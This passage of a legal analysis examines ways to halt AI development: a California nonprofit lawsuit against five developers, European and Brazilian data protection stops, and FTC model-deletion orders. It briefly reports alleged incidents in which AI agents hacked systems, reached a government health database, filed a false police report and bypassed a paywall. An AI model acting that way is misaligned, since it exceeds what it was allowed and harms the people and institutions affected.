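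Causation looks harder to show than either condition. The doctors' association responded to one written policy of one insurer, but the nonprofits have to connect their staff hours to unlawful practices at each of five developers. Hours spent helping the victim of an actual hack would be good evidence, much stronger than hours spent campaigning against superintelligence. A closer precedent is *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), in which an appeals court let an advocacy group sue a restaurant over foie gras because the group had diverted staff to the problem. However, California had banned the sale of foie gras, and it has no such ban on training stronger models.

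Plaintiffs with similar fears have done badly in federal court. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a suit by a lawyer representing himself, who wanted OpenAI barred from the state until it adopted comprehensive safety measures. The judge quoted an earlier decision against other plaintiffs worried about AI, who "are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Federal courts require an injury that has happened or is "certainly impending", and she italicised every "could" and "may" in the complaint to show that the harms it alleged were speculative. She found that the plaintiff's expertise in AI safety gave him no personal stake. She also saw no sign that an order would help when OpenAI's rivals could continue operating in Hawaii.

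The judge let the Hawaii plaintiff amend most of his claims, and OpenAI raised much the same objections again that October, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

The federal standing rule comes from the part of the US Constitution that limits federal courts, so it does not bind a state judge in San Francisco. That is presumably one reason the nonprofits sued there under state law. Suing five developers together also weakens the argument that rivals would carry on if one developer stopped, although developers outside the suit, including Chinese ones, could still do so.

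### Whether a judge should decide this at all

California courts can decline to hear a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to set complex economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused to decide whether a health insurer had unfairly shifted financial risk to an intermediary, because the court would have had to work out how the industry should finance care. A freeze on five leading AI developers has far larger stakes. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic set terms for a share sale worth up to $64.35 billion in the week of the filing, and investors presumably expect its models to improve.

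The plaintiffs can answer that a judge who applies an existing law is not making policy. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), an appeals court allowed a suit over an insurer's refusal to cover autism therapy, because the question was whether the refusals broke a statute on mental health coverage. They can also argue that the court has no agency to defer to, since no US regulator has the job of approving AI training. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction.

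This answer works well for hacking and poorly for the rest. Courts usually decide whether something is a public nuisance by weighing its harm against its social value, so a judge who applies nuisance law to AGI development faces the policy question again. The abstention doctrine is probably the plaintiffs' biggest obstacle, and it is also the one that better evidence would do least to remove.

### Proving a catastrophe that has not happened

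The Unfair Competition Law applies to anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, so the plaintiffs can sue before a disaster happens, but they have to show a realistic threat. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, described this difficulty well before the nonprofits sued. It said that US courts are good at stopping people from repeating behaviour similar to what has already killed someone, but are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people next. The post suggests comparing a developer to someone who fails to restrain a dangerous pet, and concludes that such a case could be won if the risks were widely acknowledged. Practising lawyers were more sceptical in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

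The complaint opens with incidents that the nonprofits say have already happened: besides the July breach of Hugging Face, agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

If proved, these incidents show that agents keep doing things their developers did not intend. Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of control problems substantial, but finds the requested injunction much harder to justify. He objects that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. People fly in aircraft and take medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty, because others test and monitor them. A false police report is also far from proof that AI could end humanity. The incidents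 in the opening paragraph that the complaint traces to a developer all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so the plaintiffs need separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

The nonprofits try to fill the gap with the defendants' own warnings. Courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, but they make an exception for a party's own statements. A chief executive's words can count as the company's if he was authorised to speak for it, but they are not automatically evidence against the other four developers.

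| Source of the warning | What it asserts | Likely weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, 2015 | AI will probably lead to the end of the world | Low, because OpenAI did not exist until that December |
| Elon Musk, 2023 | AI could cause "civilization destruction" | Low, because it gives no probability |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | Superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" | Low, because it only lists topics |
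| Google DeepMind paper, 2025 | AGI is plausible by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | Moderate, as research by the company's own staff |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | There is about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" | Moderate, though the estimate covers the whole field |
| Anthropic's share registration, November 2026 | The insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Higher, as a formal and recent company statement |

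Altman's remark is the most dramatic and the easiest to attack. His fuller wording, in June 2015, was that AI would "sort of lead to the end of the world". Another plaintiff against the company concedes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking.

Even Anthropic's registration statement has limits as evidence. Companies selling shares list everything that could go wrong because investors may sue over a risk they leave out. The passage also describes only the size of a possible disaster, not its likelihood.

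The warnings are more useful as proof of what the developers knew. California's lead paint ruling depended partly on what the paint makers knew, and these developers can hardly deny having thought about the danger. If the plaintiffs win on this basis, though, company lawyers will advise executives to stop discussing AI risk in public, which would be a loss.

### What "more capable" would mean in an order

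California judges, like federal ones, will not punish someone for contempt if the order is unclear, and "more capable" is hard to define clearly. In the invented example below, the first column shows the scores of a developer's best model on November 12, and the second shows the scores of its next model.

| Test (score out of 100) | Model on November 12 | Next model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing software | 70 | 76 |
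| Answering medical questions | 80 | 62 |
| Breaking into computers | 45 | 55 |
| Average, equal weights | 65 | 64.3 |
| Average, hacking counted twice | 60 | 62 |

Whether the next model is "more capable" depends on the rule someone chooses for comparing test scores. If a higher score on any test is enough, the model is illegal, but so is practically every new model, including one that is worse at hacking and better at diagnosis. If a model has to score higher on every test, the next model is legal even though it is better at hacking, and a developer could get any model approved by making it worse at medicine. If the scores are averaged, the next model is legal when the tests have equal weight and illegal when hacking counts twice.

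The baseline has further problems. In the wording EconoTimes reports, "their most capable systems" could mean each developer's best system or the best system among all five developers. Under the first reading, Meta could never catch up with Anthropic. Under the second it could, which would be odd for a freeze to allow. It is also unclear whether unreleased models count. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of the filing, so it would want the baseline to include that model.

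The word "systems" matters too, because better tools can make an agent considerably more capable even if its model stays the same. An engineer who improved the tools might therefore breach the order without training anything. Developers also cannot know for sure how capable a new model will be until it is at least partly trained, and by then they may have broken the order.

The second prohibition avoids some of this because it concerns who does the research. It should be possible to tell from a developer's records whether a person or an AI system launched an experiment. But "autonomously" also needs a definition. If an AI system designs a thousand experiments and a researcher approves them all with little review, it is unclear who directed the research.

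A judge could make the first prohibition enforceable by naming a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking and designing pathogens, and setting the tests, test conditions and maximum scores. In the example, the next model would then fail because of its hacking score alone, regardless of its medical knowledge. The judge could also cap the computing power used in training, which engineers know in advance, or adopt a measure such as the perplexity limit that OpenAI's leaders suggested 18 days after the filing. These limits would all be narrower than what the plaintiffs want, and developers could try to game them.

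### The case by early December 2026

The case number is blank in the complaint that the plaintiffs' lawyers published. Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published on November 18, mentions no ruling, transfer or answer from the companies. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so even a company that received it on the day of filing would have until mid-December.

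The defendants may try to move the case to federal court. They can't do so merely because the parties come from different states. That ground is unavailable when a defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and four of the five developers have their headquarters in California. The defendants would have to argue that the dispute depends on federal law. If they succeeded and a federal judge then found that the nonprofits lacked standing, the judge would have to send the case back to San Francisco instead of dismissing it.

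Press accounts of the filing do not mention a motion for a temporary injunction. California's test for one would suit the plaintiffs better than the federal test in *Winter*, because it uses a sliding scale like the one Justice Ginsburg preferred. But the plaintiffs would normally have to post a bond against the developers' losses, and four nonprofits could hardly afford one large enough for a pause at companies of this size.

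Without a temporary injunction, the developers can keep releasing stronger models while the case proceeds. If the plaintiffs won in 2028, an order tied to November 12, 2026 would require the defendants to withdraw models that many people had used for more than a year. Each release makes the requested order more disruptive and gives a judge another reason to refuse it.

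## Data protection authorities that ordered AI services and training to stop

Florida and the nonprofits had not visibly slowed any developer by early December 2026. Data protection authorities had stopped AI services and training years earlier, and much faster. In March 2023, Italy's regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country within days of a data leak, without going to court. Data protection authorities regulate the use of personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. They can act against AI companies because developers train models on such data and chatbots collect more of it.

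### The power to ban processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires every organisation that processes personal data to have a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that is not outweighed by the interests of the people concerned. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban processing. An organisation that ignores a ban risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

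The GDPR's definition of processing covers collecting, storing and using personal data. A training set taken from the web contains names, posts and photographs, so training on it is processing. Running a chatbot also counts as processing, because users type in facts about themselves and other people. One order can therefore stop both, but it can't stop training on data that contain nothing personal, however dangerous the resulting model might be.

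If a company has its main European office in an EU country, that country's authority normally leads on cross-border cases. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. The lead authority must show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.

Article 66 allows an exception to this in urgent cases. Any authority concerned may take provisional measures, but only for its own territory and for no more than three months. For longer or wider measures, it has to ask the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, for an urgent decision. Norway's authority took both steps in 2023 over Meta's personalised advertising. It imposed a three-month ban with a daily fine of one million kroner, and the board then instructed the Irish authority to extend the ban across Europe.

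None of the four stops below used Article 66.

| Stop | Legal ground | What had to cease | How long | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT in Italy | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Processing data of people in Italy | March 30 to April 28, 2023 | OpenAI met the regulator's conditions |
| Meta in Brazil | Brazil's General Data Protection Law | Training on personal data | July 2 to August 30, 2024 | The regulator approved a compliance plan |
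| X in Ireland | Irish Data Protection Act, section 134 | Training on certain European posts | From August 9, 2024, later made permanent | An undertaking ended the court case but not the stop |
| DeepSeek in Italy | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Processing data of users in Italy | From January 30, 2025 | The order set no end date |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. He acted alone under an internal rule for urgent cases, and his colleagues ratified the order on April 8. He did not need Article 66, because OpenAI had no recognised main office in the EU and so no lead authority.

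The leak drew the Garante's attention, but the order rested on wider complaints. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four findings:

- OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for training on those data.
- ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.
- Nothing kept out children under 13.

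The order did not require OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, but the company blocked Italians because it could hardly serve them without processing their data. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

OpenAI's managers met the regulators by video on April 5. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out seven conditions for a restart, which OpenAI had to meet by April 30. The company had to publish an explanation of how it trained on personal data and show it to users before they signed up. It had to give people in Italy online tools to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. It also had to let users object to training on their own chats, and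 ask them their age before they entered. Finally, it had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead.

These resumption conditions are much better than the one OpenAI set itself in September 2026, which was to feel confident in its safeguards. Anyone in Italy with a browser could check most of them. But they did not fully address the hardest question, the legal basis for training. The Garante had found no proper basis, yet its condition on legal bases covered only data from ChatGPT's users. People whose data OpenAI had gathered elsewhere got an explanation and a way to object. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted that it remained unclear whether OpenAI had lawfully collected the data it had already trained on, or would delete it on request.

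ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after the order, with a new "welcome back" page and a form for opting out of training. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI applied many of the changes prompted by the order across Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the new information also went to users outside Europe.

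After the restart, OpenAI still had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for verifying ages by May 31. The Garante later accused OpenAI of failing to carry out the campaign as ordered. This is a good reason to require every important condition to be met before the restart, since the regulator loses most of its leverage once the service is back.

### The fine that a Rome court annulled

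The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million on November 2, 2024. It cited OpenAI for not running the required campaign, not reporting the leak to the Garante, not identifying a legal basis for training, providing poor information and not checking ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in newspapers and on radio, television and the internet.

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

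The Garante had opened its formal case against OpenAI 20 days before the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base on February 15, 2024. It argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by then, and it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, she held that a company can gain a lead authority at any point before the final decision, and that the pending case then moves to that authority. Otherwise a court would have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before it knew which authority was allowed to investigate.

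She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), from the law firm ADVANT Nctm's newsletter, calls the outcome a procedural defeat that is in practice a defeat on the merits. The Garante could challenge the judgment only on points of law, before Italy's Court of Cassation.

The annulment did not affect the 2023 stop, which had ended long before and which OpenAI had not challenged in this case, but it matters for future stops. A developer under investigation can open an office in another EU country and, if the authority there recognises it as the developer's main office, have the case transferred to that authority from the regulator that started it. Italy could now stop ChatGPT by itself only in exceptional cases. The judgment mentions breaches that affect only one country, cases that the lead authority declines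 to handle, and urgent measures under Article 66.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no such office in January 2025, when millions of people downloaded its chatbot within days. The Garante (2025) asked the two companies behind the chatbot how they used personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30, the Garante called the reply entirely unsatisfactory, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

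The companies' legal position was weak because the GDPR covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. Romano writes in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* that the Garante issued the order because it thought the opacity of DeepSeek's data practices endangered users' fundamental rights.

The Garante first imposed a temporary limitation on OpenAI and then set conditions. Its limitation on DeepSeek was "definitive" from the start, as D'Ottavio explains in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. It therefore remains in force until the Garante withdraws it or a court annuls it. The difference probably has more to do with the companies' replies than with their chatbots, because OpenAI offered to cooperate at once and DeepSeek denied that there was anything to discuss.

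Such an order is difficult to enforce. A regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office, so it depends on app stores and internet providers to block the service. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so the order could not stop Italians from running them on their own computers, which would send no data to China.

### X's undertaking in Ireland

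X, Elon Musk's social network, has its European base in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its lead authority. On May 7, 2024, X began using European users' public posts to train Grok, an AI chatbot. At first, users could object by making their accounts private or writing to the company. X added a proper opt-out only in mid-July, and a technical mistake delayed it for some users.

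The commission asked X to stop using the data or to delay the next version of Grok, and X refused. A ban under the GDPR's ordinary procedure would have taken too long, so the commission used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when the need is urgent. No lead authority in Europe had taken such action before, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

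At the hearing on August 8, X asked for more time to respond. Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data* reported that Justice Leonie Reynolds would not grant an adjournment without "a certain form of undertaking". An undertaking is a formal promise made to a court or regulator in place of an order, and breaking one made to a court can be contempt. X promised to stop processing the disputed posts at 10:30 the next morning. On September 4 it made the promise permanent and agreed to delete the data. Its lawyer said the company had already deleted the data, and the judge struck out the case, as The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reported.

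The undertaking was far narrower than the orders the commission had sought, which covered training "any machine learning, large language or other AI systems". X called those orders "draconian" and said they might force it to shut down in Europe. This claim had some basis, because social networks use machine learning to choose which posts people see. The undertaking avoided the problem by covering only posts that X had processed for Grok between May 7 and August 1.

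The commission got an immediate stop without having to win a complicated case, and X avoided a finding that it had broken the law, but no judge decided whether training on the posts was lawful. The Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the European Data Protection Board that same day for an opinion on personal data in AI training. The commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

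X's undertaking also did not stop the release of the next version of Grok. The commission had warned in court that this version was due in August, and said X had trained it on Europeans' data. Grok-2 came out in the middle of that month, within a week of the undertaking.

### Brazil's order and its daily fine

On July 2, 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that let it train generative AI on personal data. Meta also had to stop such training in all its products, including on data about people who didn't use them. The law firm Campos Thomaz (2024) reports that Meta had to prove compliance by submitting a declaration signed by its data protection officer, an executive or a legal representative. Such a declaration gives the signatory a reason to make sure training has stopped, though it is weak evidence that it has.

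Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On July 10 the regulator upheld the order but gave the company longer to prove compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Meta then suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta decides to suspend its generative AI tools in Brazil* (2024), although the order covered only its privacy policy and AI training.

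The penalty for disobeying the order was 50,000 reais a day, which Jikguard's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil* (2024) converts to roughly $9,000. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, or about $450 million a day.

| | Amount | Time Meta needed to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One day's fine | $9,000 | Under 2 seconds |
| Fines for all 59 days of the stop | $531,000 | Under 2 minutes |
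| Maximum GDPR fine, at 4% of turnover | $6.6 billion | About 15 days |

Two months of fines for ignoring the order would have totaled less than Meta spends on a few engineers, so the fine can't explain why Meta obeyed. Meta had reason to fear a harsher response in Brazil, which has more than 200 million people and is the second-largest market for WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Judges had blocked WhatsApp across the country in 2015 and 2016, and the data protection law lets the ANPD prohibit data processing altogether. The same fine would put very little pressure on a company that does little business in Brazil or is willing to leave.

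The ANPD lifted its stop order on August 30 after approving a compliance plan. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan* lists the plan's main elements as notifications to Facebook and Instagram users, a clearer privacy notice and information about the right to object. Meta began sending the notifications four days later, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Following data protection authority's demand, Meta will inform users* (2024), which reproduces a Reuters report. Meta could therefore go ahead with much the same training as before, but without the data of anyone who objected.

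### Why a Cologne court let Meta train

In Europe, Meta had postponed similar plans in June 2024 after regulators raised concerns. The following spring, it announced that it would train on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users from May 27, 2025. This time it offered an opt-out about six weeks ahead and removed some identifying details from the data. The Irish commission, which is also Meta's lead authority, did not prohibit the training but asked Meta to report on the safeguards that October.

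Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for a temporary injunction. The court heard the case on May 22 and refused the injunction the next day. Because the case was urgent, the court made only a summary assessment of whether the facts were more likely true than not, then applied the three-part test for a legitimate interest.

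1. Meta needed a legitimate interest. The court accepted a commercial one, an AI assistant adapted to regional habits.
2. The processing had to be necessary for that purpose. The consumer organisation suggested anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's chats with Meta's AI. The court was not convinced that any of these would work as well.
3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh Meta's. The posts were already public and search engines could find them, and users could object or make them private.

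The third step was the closest call. The court acknowledged that people who posted before June 26, 2024 could not have expected this use, and that people who appear in someone else's post have no effective way to opt out. It also accepted that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta replied that it would exclude such data from future training, so the information would gradually disappear from later models.

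The judges considered only the consequences of training itself. They left disinformation and other harm from the finished AI to separate proceedings, much as Judge Lee set aside the damage done by Claude's outputs in *Concord*.

The court had more difficulty with sensitive data, such as facts about health or religion. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data, and the court had no doubt that the posts contained some. People who publish sensitive facts about themselves lose this protection, but they cannot waive it for someone else they mention. The EU's Court of Justice had also ruled in an earlier case against Meta that one sensitive item can make it unlawful to process an entire mixed data set.

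The Cologne judges avoided that result by drawing on a 2019 ruling on search engines, under which the ban on sensitive data applied only once the person concerned had asked for a link to be removed. They reasoned that the ban should likewise apply to untargeted AI training only after such a request. They added that EU lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI and could not have meant to make training on large data sets impossible.

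This is the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine can remove a link in seconds, but the judges accepted that Meta could not fully remove a person's data from a trained model. A right that depends on a person making a request is worth much less if the request comes too late to take effect. The court left open whether a court hearing the full trial should refer the question to the Court of Justice. Its ruling is final for the urgent case, but the parties can still bring separate main proceedings, as heise online's *Urgent decision* notes.

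The Cologne outcome can be reconciled with the Irish and Brazilian stops. X had started training before it offered a proper opt-out, and Brazil let Meta resume once people knew about the training and could refuse. In the Cologne case, Meta had informed people and let them opt out before it began training. As these authorities applied it, data protection law mainly regulates how a developer obtains its data rather than whether the model should exist.

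### What happened to the trained models

ChatGPT returned to Italy with new notices and controls, but none of the Garante's nine conditions required OpenAI to destroy or retrain a model. X's undertaking covered the posts but did not mention the versions of Grok trained on them. Brazil's suspension applied to Meta's policy and further processing.

These stops came too late for people whose data had already been used to train a model. Justice Reynolds seems to have had this in mind when she called the Irish application urgent, noting that X was already training Grok on posts collected before the new opt-out. A regulator that wants to undo training must also order the model's deletion.

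### Urgent powers after 2024

Shortly before Meta was due to start training in May 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened urgent proceedings to keep Germans' data out of the training for at least three months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Three months is the most that Article 66 allows without the board's help. The commissioner had told the Cologne court that he considered Meta's use of newer posts lawful in principle, and he dropped the proceedings after its ruling. The lead authority had already declined to prohibit the training, so a German ban would still have let Meta train on other users' posts and add the German ones later.

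In 2026, following complaints about Grok, Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, wrote in a technical note that its inspectors had repeatedly tested the chatbot and found situations within the regulator's powers. The note identifies two sources of risk: training on large amounts of personal data, and the creation of lifelike images and voices. A regulator worried about fake images of real people could order a company to switch off that function, and the company could comply by adding a filter while keeping the model and the training data.

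## Orders to delete models and training data

Unlike X's undertaking over Grok, a deletion order can require a company to destroy a trained model as well as its training data if the company obtained or used that data unlawfully.

The argument for destroying the model as well as the data is that the company wanted the data to build the model, so if it deletes only the data, it keeps most of what it gained. Rohit Chopra, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in 2021 that the photo company Everalbum should "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The FTC's commissioners had previously voted to let companies that broke data protection law keep their algorithms.

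A deletion order removes an existing model, which a ban on training does not do, but it normally lets the company immediately train another one on lawful data. It is therefore of little use against a dangerous model whose training data were lawful.

### Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that the app switched on face recognition automatically for users outside three US states and the European Union, and that Everalbum kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts.

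WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight. According to the FTC, they collected children's data without properly telling parents or getting their consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers.

| | Everalbum (2021) | WW and Kurbo (2022) | Rite Aid (settled 2023, approved 2024) |
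| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data to delete | Photos and videos from closed accounts, within 30 days; face embeddings made without consent, within 90 days | Children's data, unless parents consented within 30 days | Photos and videos used for facial recognition, within 45 days |
| Models to delete | Any developed with Ever users' biometric data, within 90 days | Any developed with the children's data | Any derived from the photos and videos, within 45 days |
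| Proof | Sworn statements, and a sworn report after a year | A written statement on the data and a sworn one on the models | A sworn statement, plus confirmations from outside recipients |
| Future use | Allowed with users' express consent | Allowed with parents' consent | No facial recognition in shops for five years |

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum covers models developed "in whole or in part" with users' data, so the company would have to delete a model even if photos from its Ever app made up 1% of the training set.

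The WW order requires the deletion of any models trained on the data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC did not allege that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data. The law firm sees the requirement as a penalty for a use that may never have happened. It is easier to defend as a precaution, because the regulator may not know what the company built, and the company has nothing to delete if no such model exists.

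Rite Aid's order is the only one of the three that also bans a future activity. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets the ban at five years. To start again after that, Rite Aid would have to assess the risks, test the system on people who had agreed to it, and hold "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that its results were likely to be accurate. The company never had to meet these conditions, because it closed its last stores in October 2025.

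None of the three orders took away a product that customers relied on. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020. Ever closed in August 2020, according to the law firm Weil, while the facial recognition business carried on as Paravision. Paravision said it had already released a newer model that used no Ever data. The orders are therefore weak evidence that the FTC could make a frontier developer destroy its main model. The developer would surely fight such an order in court.

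### Consent orders and what happens after a breach

All three cases ended in settlements. For a consent order, FTC staff draft a complaint and the company agrees to terms. The Commission then publishes the agreement for 30 days of public comment before making the order final. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court.

Because the companies settled, no judge decided in a contested case whether the FTC can order a company to destroy a model. A developer that refused to settle could cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money for consumers, because injunctions govern future conduct. The developer could argue that destroying a model likewise punishes past conduct. The FTC's best answer is that a company keeps benefiting from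 the violation as long as it uses the model.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC asked Congress for that power in its letter finalising the Everalbum order. WW did pay a $1.5 million penalty, because breaking the federal rule on children's privacy carries one.

Breaking a final order is more expensive. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. A company that kept a forbidden model for a year would owe up to about $19.4 million, roughly six hours of OpenAI's revenue, if a court treated the model as one continuing violation. The total could be much larger if the FTC counted more than one. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated an earlier order. An executive who signs a false statement also risks prosecution for perjury, which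 may deter people more than a fine on their employer.

Everalbum's order lasts at least 20 years. It lets FTC staff demand further sworn reports, inspect records, pose as customers and interview employees who agree to it. These powers could expose a company that kept selling a forbidden model, but they would be much less likely to uncover a copy stored offline. The FTC also promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report, with trade secrets removed, after the World Privacy Forum objected that people would otherwise have to file requests for it (World Privacy Forum, *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*).

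### How the FTC undid the Rytr order

Rytr sells an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews. In December 2024 the FTC banned the company from offering any AI service for generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes this as the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or drop those that "unduly burden AI innovation".

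The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives a legal reason. The 2024 complaint had not alleged that any customer published a false review or that Rytr knew of one, and the tool had honest uses. The FTC quoted its chair, Andrew Ferguson, who had argued in his 2024 dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and typewriters.

This legal argument is reasonable, but the majority had already rejected it in 2024. The Commission's membership had since changed, and Ferguson was now one of only two commissioners, who voted 2–0. The statute lets the FTC reopen an order whenever it believes the public interest requires it, and Rytr agreed, so no party was left to defend the ban.

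Rytr could resume selling its review service immediately, but a company that had destroyed a model would get nothing back from a similar decision, except perhaps permission to train it again. Deletion orders are therefore harder to reverse than bans once the company has obeyed. This protects them from a change of government but also makes mistaken orders more harmful.

### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

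The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported on September 30, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, that the investigation also covered METR, the organisation that had investigated OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face breach.

On October 14 the FTC sent the two developers civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for evidence. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subpoenas concerned possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands do not accuse either company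 of breaking the law.

If the FTC found that a developer had misled customers about safety, it could order the developer to stop making the claims, but that order would not stop the model. To go further, the FTC would probably have to call weak containment of agents an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The developer's lawyers would quote the Rytr decision, in which the FTC faulted its own complaint for failing to show any injury. The decision would help them less here, because the agents' break-ins did happen.

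A settlement along those lines could borrow from Rite Aid's order. A developer might promise not to run agents with internet access until tests had shown that its sandboxes contained them, and to stop running them if later tests showed otherwise.

The FTC can also ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction against a company that is breaking the law or about to. The FTC Act requires the judge to weigh the equities and the agency's likelihood of success, and courts have traditionally not made the agency prove irreparable harm. Defendants can argue that *Starbucks v. McKinney* changed this, but the statute in that case, unlike the FTC Act, did not set out its own test. The FTC also doesn't have to post a bond. In principle, it is better placed than Florida or the four nonprofits to get a US court to order a quick halt.

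A deletion order is a poor fit for the security incidents, which concern what agents did rather than how the developers obtained training data. Children's data are a more realistic route to such an order. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of its residents under 13 use ChatGPT, and the FTC enforces the federal children's privacy law that it applied to WW. If OpenAI had knowingly collected these children's chats without their parents' consent and trained on them, an order worded like WW's would cover every model it had developed even partly with those chats, though the FTC could ask for less.

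### Destroying infringing copies

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act provides its own destruction remedy. While a case is pending, a court may impound allegedly infringing copies. In a final judgment, it may order "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies it has found infringing. Both powers are discretionary and extend to articles used to reproduce such copies, such as printing plates and master tapes.

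The New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The request depends on whether a model counts as either a copy of the articles or a tool for making copies, like a printing plate. A model that can recite an article fits either description better than one that has only learned from it how journalists write.

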